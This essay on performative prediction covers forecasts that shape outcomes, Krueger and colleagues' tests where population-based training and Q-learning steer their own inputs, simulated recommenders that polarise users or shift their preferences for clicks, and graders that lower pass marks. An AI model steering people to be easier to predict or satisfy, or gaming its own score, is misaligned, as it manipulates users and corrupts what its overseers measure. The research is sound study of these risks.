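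Finding a stable model is hard even if people's responses are only slightly too strong. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once εβ/γ is just above 1, the problem is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Nobody knows an efficient method for finding one in every game.

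Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by letting the grader use a mixture of models. They use online learning, in which a learner updates its model after every round. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model it could have picked with hindsight. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero, and many standard training methods qualify. Suppose a grader runs such an algorithm for T rounds and then picks one of its T models at random for each use. Farina and Perdomo prove that, on the data this mixture brings about, no single model would beat the mixture by more than the regret per round. They assume nothing about how people respond. The proof works because the grader chooses each model before seeing that model's data, so the losses it records are a fair sample of the losses the model causes.

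For the clinic, this means retraining on all its past data instead of only the latest round. Its forecasts then run 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching one half, which in this case is also the best forecast available. Farina and Perdomo extend the result to several graders that affect the same people, such as competing navigation apps, and to people who respond to the whole history of models. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo also look for stable mixtures that take few deployments, because deploying a new model often costs much more than collecting data.

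These results help explain why common training methods don't usually produce runaway feedback, but they don't show that the outcome is good. In the all-or-none example, a grader that forecasts 0 in every round has no regret, because nobody complies and no other model could have done better on those data. Farina and Perdomo leave open the question of when a stable solution is also optimal.

### Passing every test on its own data

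Suppose the test office's stable model forecasts pass rates of 75% for North and 25% for South, and the actual rates match exactly. At least three different situations would produce these results.

| Influence of the forecast | North's pass rate without forecasts | South's pass rate without forecasts | Gap that the forecasts created |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 25% | 0 points |
| 2 points for every 10 | 70% | 30% | 10 points |
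| 10 points for every 10 | 50% | 50% | 50 points |

In the last row the schools are equally good, and the whole difference in their results comes from the forecasts. The office's records are the same in all three cases, so no test on them can show which case is true. The model would be calibrated, retraining would leave it unchanged, and every rival model would do worse on the same data. Another ten years of results under the same model wouldn't help either.

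Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove a general version of this in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. If a model always gives the same forecast to people with the same features, its data can't in general separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the features. Nobody from North ever received South's forecast, so we can't compare people from North who received different forecasts.

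A model can get good results on such data even when its use does serious harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. The hospital builds a model to predict who will survive for six months, and stops treating patients with a poor forecast. Those patients have fast-growing tumours, which respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

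Suppose half of the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. Of those with slow tumours, 60% survive six months whether treated or not. Of those with fast tumours, 45% survive with radiotherapy and 25% without it. Hospitals often judge a model by how well it ranks patients, using the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the model gives a random survivor a better forecast than a random non-survivor, with ties counted as half. When the hospital adopts the model, the AUC rises from 0.58 to 0.68, while 20 more of every 100 patients with fast tumours die within six months. The hospital could easily take the higher AUC as evidence that the model is working.

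A rise in AUC can be good or bad news, depending on what the hospital did before. If it had treated nobody and then began treating patients with good forecasts, a rise would mean those patients were surviving longer. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment can't have changed outcomes, so it was no use for deciding on treatment. Conversely, if a school predicts which pupils will drop out and then helps them to stay, its predictions should turn out to be wrong.

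A grader that keeps its old models may be able to estimate its own influence. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) assumes that the average outcome is a fixed part, which doesn't depend on the model, plus b times the model's prediction. (He writes β for b, which would clash with the smoothness above.) If b is below 1, the stable prediction is

fixed part ÷ (1 − b)

For North, this is 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25 points, measured from 50%. The grader's influence accounts for a share b of the pattern it reports. Here b is 0.2, or 5 of the 25 points.

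The grader can find b as it retrains by dividing each change in a forecast by the previous change. North's forecast rose by 4 points and then by 0.8, so b is 0.8 ÷ 4, or 0.2. The method fails if the candidates or the roads also changed in the meantime. It also fails once the model has settled, because the changes are then zero.

Hardt also shows that a penalty on large predictions makes retraining settle even when b is well above 1. If the influence is the same for everyone, the predictions have the right proportions but the wrong size, so North would still come out ahead of South. If the influence differs between groups, even the order can be wrong. For example, two schools that would both have been 10 points above average could settle at 12.5 and 20 points if b were 0.2 for one and 0.5 for the other.

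A more direct check is to give some people one of two forecasts at random, then test whether outcomes differ between the two groups. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose doing this before anyone trains a model. In the all-or-none example, a handful of people would be enough to show that the forecast determines compliance. Smaller effects require many more people. By their formula, detecting a difference between 50% and 60% compliance takes about 190 people in each group, and a difference between 50% and 51% takes about 19,000. Groups of these sizes still give only about an even chance of detecting the effect, because the expected difference is just large enough to be statistically significant.

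Random forecasts can also be unethical, for instance if they decide who gets cancer treatment. The simple version of the test also assumes that a forecast affects everyone in the same way. If a poor forecast led half the candidates who received it to practise and the other half to give up, the groups given different forecasts could have identical pass rates even though the forecast had changed what nearly everyone did.

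## Why a grader can gain by making people easier to grade

In the driving school example, the test office could lower its error by publishing an exaggerated forecast, because the forecast made test results within each school more uniform. This is steering, which means improving a result by changing the people rather than learning more about them.

The general argument has three premises. Some people are easier to predict or satisfy than others, and the same person can be easier at some times than at others. A grader's outputs affect which people it deals with, or what those people are like. Training rewards a good result however the grader reached it. If all three hold, there is an incentive to make people easier to grade, but a grader will act on it only if the effect changes the number that training uses.

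Suppose a grader forecasts whether each of 100 people will follow a rule, and its score is its average squared error. Fifty steady people comply 90% of the time. The other fifty are erratic and, as far as the grader can tell, comply half the time. When someone complies with probability p, the best forecast is p, and its average squared error is p(1 − p). That is 0.09 for the steady people and 0.25 for the erratic ones, or 0.17 overall. At least four changes would reduce the overall error to 0.09.

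| What changes | Average squared error | People who comply | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.17 | 70 of 100 | 70% |
| The grader finds out which 25 erratic people comply 90% of the time and which 25 comply 10% | 0.09 | 70 of 100 | 70% |
| All the erratic people start to comply 90% of the time | 0.09 | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| All the erratic people start to comply 10% of the time | 0.09 | 50 of 100 | 50% |
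| The erratic people leave | 0.09 | 45 of 50 | 90% |

A grader rewarded for accuracy gains equally from all four, although only learning leaves people unchanged. A grader rewarded for the compliance rate gains as much from driving the erratic people away as from getting them to comply, although 45 people comply in the first case and 90 in the second.

### Russell's recommender and Demski's Predict-O-Matic

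In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument about recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or articles people see. As *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) summarises it, the problem arises when developers train a recommender by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over a series of actions. If the reward is clicks, an article that gets no click today can still increase the total reward by changing what the user will click on next month. The system could therefore learn to choose articles for their long-term influence on the user as well as for how well they fit the user's present interests.

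Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* applies the argument to a machine whose only job is to forecast accurately. People act on its answers, so its answers shape events, and it comes to interfere with the world in ways nobody intended. One character recalls George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever, and imagines it happening without malice, because it would be "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error".

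The incentive to make people predictable depends on how the score works. A machine scored on its own error gains when events are easier to predict, but *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* points out that the story also contains the opposite incentive. In a prediction market, where people bet on future events, someone can profit by betting on an unlikely event and then causing it.

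The same article's real-world example of a push towards predictability is the permanent surname. In many cultures a person's name changed with age and circumstances, which made it hard for officials to keep tax registers and conscription lists. States required fixed surnames, often against local resistance. Officials did this deliberately, so the case shows that a grader can benefit from making people easier to track, but not that a forecasting system would start doing so unprompted. The article ends with a request to readers for more examples of prediction systems that make the world more predictable, which suggests that clear ones were hard to find.

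### A test with two targets

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) made this worry testable. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learning system's inputs caused by the system's own outputs. It can change who the users are, as when inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. It can also change the users themselves, as when reading a false story makes similar stories seem more believable. Sometimes the shift is intended, as when a system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing crashes.

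Saying that a system has an incentive can mean three different things, which Krueger and colleagues separate. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. For example, a recommender has an incentive to drive away unpredictable users if losing them would improve its accuracy. If training only ever compares its latest prediction with the latest click, that incentive is probably hidden, because training doesn't reward the recommender for having driven somebody away last week. A learner may fail to pursue even a revealed incentive if the behaviour is too hard to learn.

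In a complicated system, it is therefore hard to tell a hidden incentive from one the learner was too weak to pursue. Krueger and colleagues avoided this problem by using tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue the incentive if it were revealed.

In one test, a system repeatedly forecasts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, and training minimises its squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the honest forecast is zero for each. The catch is that the forecast for y₂, written ŷ₂, controls how variable y₁ will be in the next round:

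y₁ has variance s × σ², and y₂ has variance 1

in the next round, s = 0 if ŷ₂ > 0.5, and s = 1 otherwise

When s is 0, y₁ is always zero, so the system can forecast it perfectly. If σ² is 1 and the system keeps giving the same forecast, its average errors are as follows.

| Forecast for y₂ | Error on y₂ | Error on y₁ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Just over 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

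A deliberately bad forecast for y₂ raises the system's error by 0.25 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. Krueger and colleagues count a system as failing to the extent that it forecasts more than 0.5 for y₂, because it is then lowering its error by changing what it has to predict.

Ordinary training passes the test. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, adjusts each forecast in the direction that would have reduced the error just made. The error on y₂ is smallest on average when its forecast is zero, so training keeps pulling that forecast back to zero. The reduction in error on y₁ comes a round later, and training never counts it when adjusting the y₂ forecast.

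The researchers then added population-based training, which developers use to tune training settings. It trains many copies of a system side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate, which determines how much a system adjusts its forecasts after each error. Systems trained this way often failed, although the loss was the same as before.

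A high learning rate makes forecasts jump around, so some copy will sooner or later forecast more than 0.5 for y₂. That copy then has an easier y₁ to forecast, scores better than the others and is copied. This can happen without any foresight that a bad forecast now makes the next round easier. Failures were more common with more copies, which make such an outlier more likely, and with shorter intervals, which make selection more frequent.

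### Short-sighted training that is not short-sighted

An apparently simple safeguard is to make a system myopic, meaning that developers train it only on the immediate result of each action. A second test shows why this is harder than it sounds. The system plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
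| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A system that always defects gets −0.5 a round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating here means giving up reward now to create better conditions later, as a recommender does when it steers its users. A properly myopic system, which optimizes only the current round's reward, should therefore defect.

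Systems with population-based training often cooperated. Some Q-learning systems also cooperated without it, even though the researchers had set them to ignore future rewards. Q-learning keeps an estimate of what each action earns. In three of five runs, the Q-learning system cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time.

This happens because the system confuses the effect of its previous action with the effect of its current one. It mostly repeats its last action, so it usually defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. Cooperating therefore looks better. If the two previous moves had been equally common, defecting would have averaged 0 and cooperating −0.5, and the system would have chosen correctly. So a developer who sets the value of future rewards to zero can still get a system that behaves as if it were investing in the future.

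### Moving learners around

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which trains several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. A learner that makes a bad forecast to get an easier next round still takes the lower score, but another learner gets the easier round, so population-based training no longer favours steering. In both tests, context swapping reduced failures almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a small population with very frequent selection, where some systems still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

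The remedy did much worse in a simulated news recommender. Each type of user has interests and a degree of loyalty to the service. At each step the simulation draws a user, more often from the loyal types, and the recommender puts one kind of article at the top. The user's interest in that kind of article always rises. Loyalty rises or falls depending on how much that type of user likes it.

Users therefore change under any recommender, but population-based training changed them more. Recommenders trained this way became accurate sooner, changed the mix of users faster, and shifted users' interests faster and further. Usually one type of user dominated within a few hundred steps. Better performance doesn't fully explain the difference, because at any given accuracy above 60% these recommenders had changed users more than ordinary ones had. Below 60% they had changed users less, so only fairly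 capable recommenders seem to have exploited the effect.

Context swapping did not work in the recommender, which is a reason for caution about small tests in general. The small tests helped identify which training methods would exploit users in a richer setting, since the method that failed them also caused more drift in the recommender, but they did not predict which remedy would work there.

### Learning versus steering

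Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, split a model's loss into a part that reflects learning and a part that reflects steering. Let R(φ, θ) be the average loss of model θ on the data that arise while model φ is in use. If θ then replaces φ, its loss is

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

The term before the brackets is how well θ fits the people as they are now, and a grader can estimate it from existing records. The term in brackets, the steering term, is the change in loss caused by θ changing the people. For the driving schools, moving from the stable model to the exaggerated forecast raises the first term from 0.188 to 0.194. But the error after publication is 0.183, so the steering term is −0.011, which more than offsets the worse fit.

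A firm that only learns chooses the model with the smallest loss on past data, but a firm that also steers people has to find out how they respond. *Performative Power* lists randomised experiments, A/B tests and explicit models of the response as ways to do that. An A/B test gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. A company that runs each version for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement is doing something close to population-based training by hand. Even if each version was trained only on the next click, the comparison favours versions that change users in ways that raise engagement within the month, whether or not the engineers know that users have changed.

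### Measuring how far a platform can move people

How much there is to gain from steering depends on how much people respond. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner measure this by performative power, the largest average change that a firm could cause in a population by any action in a chosen set:

P = sup_f (1/n) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what person u does now, z_f(u) is what that person would do if the firm took action f, and dist measures the difference between the two. The number of people is n, and sup means the highest value over all actions f. Suppose a video service has four viewers and could promote either of two channels. Promoting one would change the time they spend on political videos by 10, 0, 5 and 5 minutes a day, an average of 5. Promoting the other would change it by 30, 10, 0 and 20 minutes, an average of 15. If these are its only options, its performative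 power over political viewing is 15 minutes a day.

*Performative Power* proves that a firm's gain from steering, compared with learning alone, is at most a constant times its performative power P, provided that small changes in the data cause only small changes in the loss. A firm with no performative power therefore gains nothing by steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a firm to a business that must accept the market price, and a firm with a lot of performative power to one that can set the price. The result is only an upper limit, so a platform could have great influence over people and still gain nothing if every change it could cause left them just as hard to predict.

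In a simple model where people adapt their features to a firm's predictor, performative power is highest for a monopoly and increases if the firm can treat each person differently. It falls when people have alternatives, and reaches zero when two firms offer services that are perfect substitutes. Real services are seldom perfect substitutes, and a driving candidate or a benefits claimant usually has no other grader.

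*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how ranking affects clicks on real search engines. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and the study collected about 57,000 queries over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place reduced clicks on it by 42% on average, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, on queries where these naturally appear, the reduction was 66%. The effect seemed to be even larger on Bing, but the estimate was less precise because there were few Bing searches.

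If people had fixed preferences and looked for the best result, a result's position would not have affected their choice. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the 66% figure to estimate how much of a shopping site's traffic Google could influence. They suppose that 80% of the site's referrals come from Google, that the site is in the top two results for 70% of those, and that the average effect in those two positions is 0.8 × 66%, to allow for a weaker effect in second place. Multiplying these gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30% of the site's search referrals.

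This matters because in 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison services and giving its own a prominent box. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Both the case and the experiment concern where people click at a given moment. They are good evidence that a platform's outputs change behaviour, but they do not show that people's tastes changed or that a learning system discovered the advantage by itself.

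### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

To see whether a learning system would discover such an advantage, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender of political articles and looked for what they call user tampering. In their terms, tampering is learnable if the system can influence users' opinions and would gain reward by doing so. A system exploits it if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on opinions. This comparison separates tampering from a side effect, since a recommender can also change people's opinions by accident.

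The simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets a reward for every click. There are five users. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Showing left-wing or right-wing users an article from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this reaction from research on social media users but greatly simplified it.

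A recommender that counted only the next click would stop showing the strong left user right-wing articles once it had learned the user's tastes. One that counted clicks over 30 recommendations could gain by showing some. Eight right-wing articles would lose it 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 expected clicks. If the other 22 recommendations are all left-wing, it more than recovers those clicks as long as the chance of a click has risen from 40% to more than about 51%.

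A Q-learning system learned this strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their politics from their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it showed them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use the strategy on the centrist user, since opposing articles had no effect on that user's opinions. It behaved the same way with users it had not been trained on.

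For comparison, Kasirzadeh and Evans ran a crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It collected a similar number of clicks. They find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced tampering even though a policy that didn't deliberately tamper did about as well. But it also suggests that tampering earned little extra reward in this simulation. The comparison is imperfect, because random recommendations include some opposing articles and so polarise users a little by chance.

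### Penalising changes in preference

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared long-term training with myopic training on the same simulated users and then tried to limit the damage. Each user's preference is a direction on a circle, and users find content that points the same way most engaging. All users start near 130°. Over time they adopt preferences that they expect the available content to satisfy, an assumption taken from an economic model. Carroll and colleagues made users' choices less random around 80° and 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement from users whose preferences lay there.

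Long-term training moved users' preferences far from where they started and gathered them in one spot. Myopic training had a similar but much weaker effect, so removing the incentive to change people doesn't guarantee that they stay the same. When a recommender chose content at random, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

Carroll and colleagues then defined two "safe shifts", meaning changes in preference that they had no particular reason to distrust. In the first, users keep the preferences they started with. In the second, their preferences change as they would under random recommendations, which stands in for how people might change by themselves. They trained the penalised recommenders on the sum of three scores. These measure how well the content a user chose fits the user's preferences at the time, their starting preferences, and the preferences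 they would have had under random recommendations. A recommender that changes users into people who enjoy what it offers does well on the first score and badly on the others.

| Recommender | Judged by preferences at the time | Judged by starting preferences | Judged by preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
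| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty had the highest engagement of the four, so it would have looked best to anyone tracking only engagement. But the content it led users to had slightly negative value by their original standards.

The better evidence that the penalty works is that users' preferences stayed closer to the safe shifts in the researchers' plots. The penalised recommenders' higher totals are weaker evidence, because the recommenders were trained to increase that total. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but engagement was about 30% lower (5.28 against 7.49), a drop that a company would notice.

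A real platform can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers also trained recommenders on a model of users learned from past choices. On the original simulated users, the penalised recommender had a total of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for one without a penalty. This approach still required the researchers to assume how preferences lead to choices. They also acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to change preferences, which real settings may not encourage. And staying close to the starting preferences is a questionable ideal, since people also change their minds for good reasons.

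In both simulations, users keep taking whatever the recommender offers. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who can consume less when their opinions drift. Users who never react drift the furthest and give the platform its highest payoff. Those who cut back as they drift return to their original opinions and give the platform its lowest payoff, but in the long run they get nothing out of the service either. The model uses no field data, but it shows that the platform's gain from steering people depends partly on whether they notice and can do without the service.

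### The objection that predictors do not seek easy worlds

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that training a system to predict well makes it look for a world that is easier to predict. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky's self-described wild guess that a system trained hard to predict humans might come to like simple, human-like things that are easier to predict. Pope argues that training a network on an objective almost never gives it the goal of maximising that objective. In his view, a language model predicts text without having prediction as a goal, just as water loses gravitational energy by flowing downhill but doesn't dig deeper lake beds to lose more.

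He gives two further examples. People's brains constantly predict what they will see, yet people don't sit in dark rooms to make the task easier. (He later conceded that this slightly overstates the case, since people may come to dislike unpredictable surroundings.) And if someone tells a language model in a prompt that it can influence which texts go into its future training data, the model doesn't simply pick the most predictable ones.

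The earlier retraining examples support Pope on ordinary training. The driving test office never reached the exaggerated forecast by retraining, and in another case retraining led to the worst model available. A process that favored populations that are easy to grade would have reached that forecast and avoided that model.

But the argument at the start of this section doesn't require a system to want anything. In the two-target test, copies that happened to make their own task easier survived and the others disappeared. We can learn something about a language model's goals by asking which texts it would choose, but not how selection would change a population of models whose choices actually affected their scores. The objection therefore applies much better to some training methods than to others.

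| How developers train the system | Does training reward a change in people? |
|---|---|
| On a fixed file of past data, with no further updates | No, because the system's outputs can't alter the file |
| By repeatedly refitting it to new data | Not directly, because each new model fits people that earlier models have already changed |
| By keeping the versions with the best later results | Yes, if the people a version has changed go on to affect that version's results |
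| By reinforcement learning on long-term reward | Yes, if changing people raises later reward |

Lukas Finnveden made much the same distinction in 2019, in the comments on John_Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*. He expected training to favour models that make self-fulfilling forecasts if their forecasts can affect the data used to judge them, but probably not if developers train a model on data it can't affect and then freeze it. Maxwell was unconvinced even about the first case, because a model can't use its own forecast as evidence before making it. That is a good reason to doubt that a model would reason its way to such forecasts, but a weaker reason to doubt that training would produce them, because selection can favour a model that makes them by accident.

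Pope's objection is strong for a language model that learns to predict a fixed collection of text, which belongs in the top row of the table, but it has little force for Russell's recommender, which belongs in the bottom row. The boundary between short-term and long-term training is also less reliable than the table suggests, because the Q-learning system cooperated with its future self even after the researchers had set it to ignore the future.

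People can also become more predictable when neither they nor the system has any incentive to make them so. In the same discussion, Demski imagines someone who often asks the Predict-O-Matic what they will do and then tends to do it. Their behaviour becomes slightly more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and its next forecasts make their behaviour more regular still. He says the machine and the person are then jointly optimising for predictability, although neither is doing so alone.

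### What researchers have seen on real platforms

Some of the ingredients are already in use. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook had begun building reinforcement learning into its systems, and Carroll and colleagues describe work at YouTube and Meta that significantly improved performance. The search experiment shows that a platform can redirect people's choices on a large scale. But Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation shows why this is hard to measure. It compares a recommender with one trained on users whose opinions aren't affected by recommendations, and no company can train on such users.

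*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) provides the closest recent evidence, from a large randomised experiment on a working platform. The platform ran a temporary content moderation campaign for the public good. The campaign changed what users did, and the recommender learned from their behaviour and changed the mix of content in their feeds. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute this lasting effect to the recommender's adaptation and not just to persuasion or novelty, partly because of which content categories gained space in the feeds.

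This is field evidence that a recommender can turn a short-lived change in people into a lasting one, although the platform's staff began the change and the recommender only responded to it. The higher engagement might not be the result of steering. The researchers suggest that companies could use such campaigns to discover preferences that users already have but haven't yet shown. If that happened here, the recommender had learned more about its users. But engagement would also have risen if the campaign had given people new habits and the recommender had then reinforced them. Telling these apart would require measuring what users wanted before the campaign, without relying on their clicks.

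## When the grader lowers the standard

Changing the cut-off is easier than steering people, because steering requires finding out how they respond to the grader. If scores stay the same, lowering the cut-off never reduces the compliance rate, because everyone who met the old cut-off also meets the new one. If the grader is allowed to set the cut-off at the lowest possible score, the rate is 100% whatever people do.

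If the pass mark drops from 70 to 60, candidates who would have worked for 70 may settle for 60, but they still pass, so the pass rate does not fall. It would fall only if the lower mark made people so complacent that some who would have reached 70 now missed 60.

In the earlier example, there are 50 driving candidates, one on each mark from 50 to 99. With a cut-off of 70, 60% pass. Raising that to 80% by teaching means bringing the ten candidates on 60 to 69 up to 70, a total improvement of 55 points. Lowering the cut-off to 60 gives the same pass rate at once. With a cut-off of 50 everyone passes, so another year of lessons could not raise the rate, and an office judged on the rate alone would have no reason to pay for them.

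Many graders can't lower the standard, because somebody else sets the cut-off or would object to a change. But in American schools in the 2000s, state governments chose the cut-off and were also judged by the pass rate.

### State tests under No Child Left Behind

The No Child Left Behind Act, which Congress passed in 2001, gave states until the end of the 2013–14 school year to get all their students to a "proficient" level in reading and mathematics. Each state chose its own tests and set its own standard for proficiency, so the same student could be rated proficient in one state but not in another.

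To compare the bars, the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a federal agency, places them on the scale of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test that a sample of students takes in each state. For example, if 70% of a state's students meet its bar, and the top 70% score 241 or more on NAEP, the bar is equivalent to a NAEP score of 241 (Yee and Cramer, *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales*, 2026). Statisticians do this for each school in the NAEP sample and then combine the results (NCES, *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales*, technical notes, 2026).

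Suppose ten students at a school score 190, 200, 210, 215, 222, 228, 235, 241, 250 and 262 on NAEP. If seven of them are rated proficient on the state's own test, the state's standard is equivalent to a NAEP score of about 215. If only four are, it is equivalent to about 235.

The method never compares the same student's results on the two tests, so it would place a bar on the NAEP scale even if the tests had nothing in common. NCES therefore checks how well the estimated bar reproduces the share of proficient students in each school and, if the error is too large, warns readers not to rely on the estimate.

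A mapped bar can also fall when nobody has lowered the cut-off. If teachers at the school above drilled students in question types common on the state test, nine of the ten might meet the same cut-off without doing any better on NAEP. The mapped bar would then drop from 215 to 200. The method alone can't distinguish a lower standard from gaming, or from real progress in something only the state test covers.

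### Which way the bars moved

*NCES Finds States Lowered 'Proficiency' Bar* (Viadero, 2009) reports that the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) compared the proficiency standards of 47 states in 2005 and 2007. It found that standards had become less rigorous in at least 26 instances and stricter in 12. Mark Schneider, who ran NCES for most of that period, thought many states were changing their standards because the 2014 deadline was approaching, though the agency itself did not allege this. An early version of the article said that most states had lowered their standards, but the corrected version says that, among states that changed their tests, the tests became less rigorous nearly half the time.

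Some states had other explanations. Wyoming's bar fell in both subjects and both grades studied after the state replaced a test that carried no consequences for schools with one partly designed by panels of teachers. A state official said the two tests were not comparable. Montana's bar rose although the state had made no dramatic or deliberate change to its tests. Andrew Ho, a testing expert at Harvard, told Viadero that most states had not changed their cut scores (the marks needed for each level), and that results on one test were rising faster than on the other.

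The results are mixed over a longer period. NCES's *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (2011) counted 79 cases between 2005 and 2009 in which a state had changed its test for a given grade and subject. The standard became less strict in 40 cases, became stricter in 25 and stayed about the same in 14. But for changes made between 2007 and 2009, it became stricter in 21 of 34 cases and less strict in only five. If the deadline had been the main reason states lowered their standards, the standards should have kept falling as it approached.

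Even among the 40 states with comparable tests in 2007 and 2009, at least half in each grade and subject reported changes in proficiency that differed significantly from the changes on NAEP. In most of these states, the state's own figures looked better. A grader can therefore report more progress than an outside test shows, even without changing its cut-off.

States later raised their bars a long way. In Yee and Cramer's data on fourth-grade reading in 48 states, 26 states had a bar for proficient below Basic, the lower of NAEP's two main levels, in 2013. Only one did in 2019, and two did in 2022. Congress had replaced No Child Left Behind in 2015 with a law that set no deadline for getting every student to proficient, so states had less to gain from a low bar. But nearly all states had also worked together on common academic standards from 2009, which could explain much of the rise without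 any change in incentives.

A strict bar is weak evidence of good schools. In its study of the 2005 and 2007 tests, NCES found that a bar's strictness accounted for only about 10% of the variation between states in fourth-grade NAEP results and less than 7% in eighth grade.

### Oklahoma's new cut scores

Oklahoma's education department scored one year's tests with both the old and new cut scores, so the effect of the change can be separated from changes in performance. KGOU's *Oklahoma’s education department quietly made changes that will cause big jumps in* (2024) reports results from an internal analysis. KGOU's *Stricter scoring causes major drop in Oklahoma math, reading test results* (2025) gives the figures for the next year, when the state went back to the old cut scores.

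| Students proficient or above in English | 2024, new cut scores | 2024, old cut scores | 2025, old cut scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third grade | 51% | 28% | 27% |
| Fifth grade | 59% | 26% | 26% |

The share of fifth graders reported as proficient rose 31 percentage points, from 28% in 2023 to 59% in 2024. The new cut scores raised it by 33 points, and slightly weaker performance lowered it by 2.

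The department told districts that it was setting new expectations, but didn't tell them that these accounted for most of the rise. Schools worked this out themselves. Rick Cobb, a district superintendent, thought students were probably recovering some of what they had lost in the pandemic, "but we didn't reverse 20% of it in one year".

In 2017 the state adopted stricter cut scores, which reduced some proficiency rates by as much as 43 points. Officials briefed the media before releasing the results, and replaced the old scale of 400 to 990 with one of 200 to 399 so that nobody would compare the two years. When they lowered the standard in 2024, they kept the same scale. Marianne Perie, an assessment expert who had worked on the 2017 change, said it hurts people's understanding of the results "when we change things underneath but don't change things on the surface".

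It isn't clear that anyone meant to inflate the figures. The department had asked 66 teachers to recommend the new cut scores, and states often reset them after revising their academic standards or when a new administration takes over. One superintendent, Kyle Hilterbran, thought the old bar was too high. But because the public wasn't warned, districts and parents had good reason to read a change in the cut scores as a change in what children could do.

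After journalists uncovered the change, the commission that had approved it voted to restore the old cut scores. The Office of Educational Quality and Accountability's *Understanding Oklahoma’s 2025 Assessment Results* (2025) says the commission wanted to align the state with NAEP, make sure that students labelled proficient were on track for college or a career, and close an "honesty gap". The term usually means the difference between the share of students a state calls proficient and the share who reach Proficient, the higher of NAEP's two main levels.

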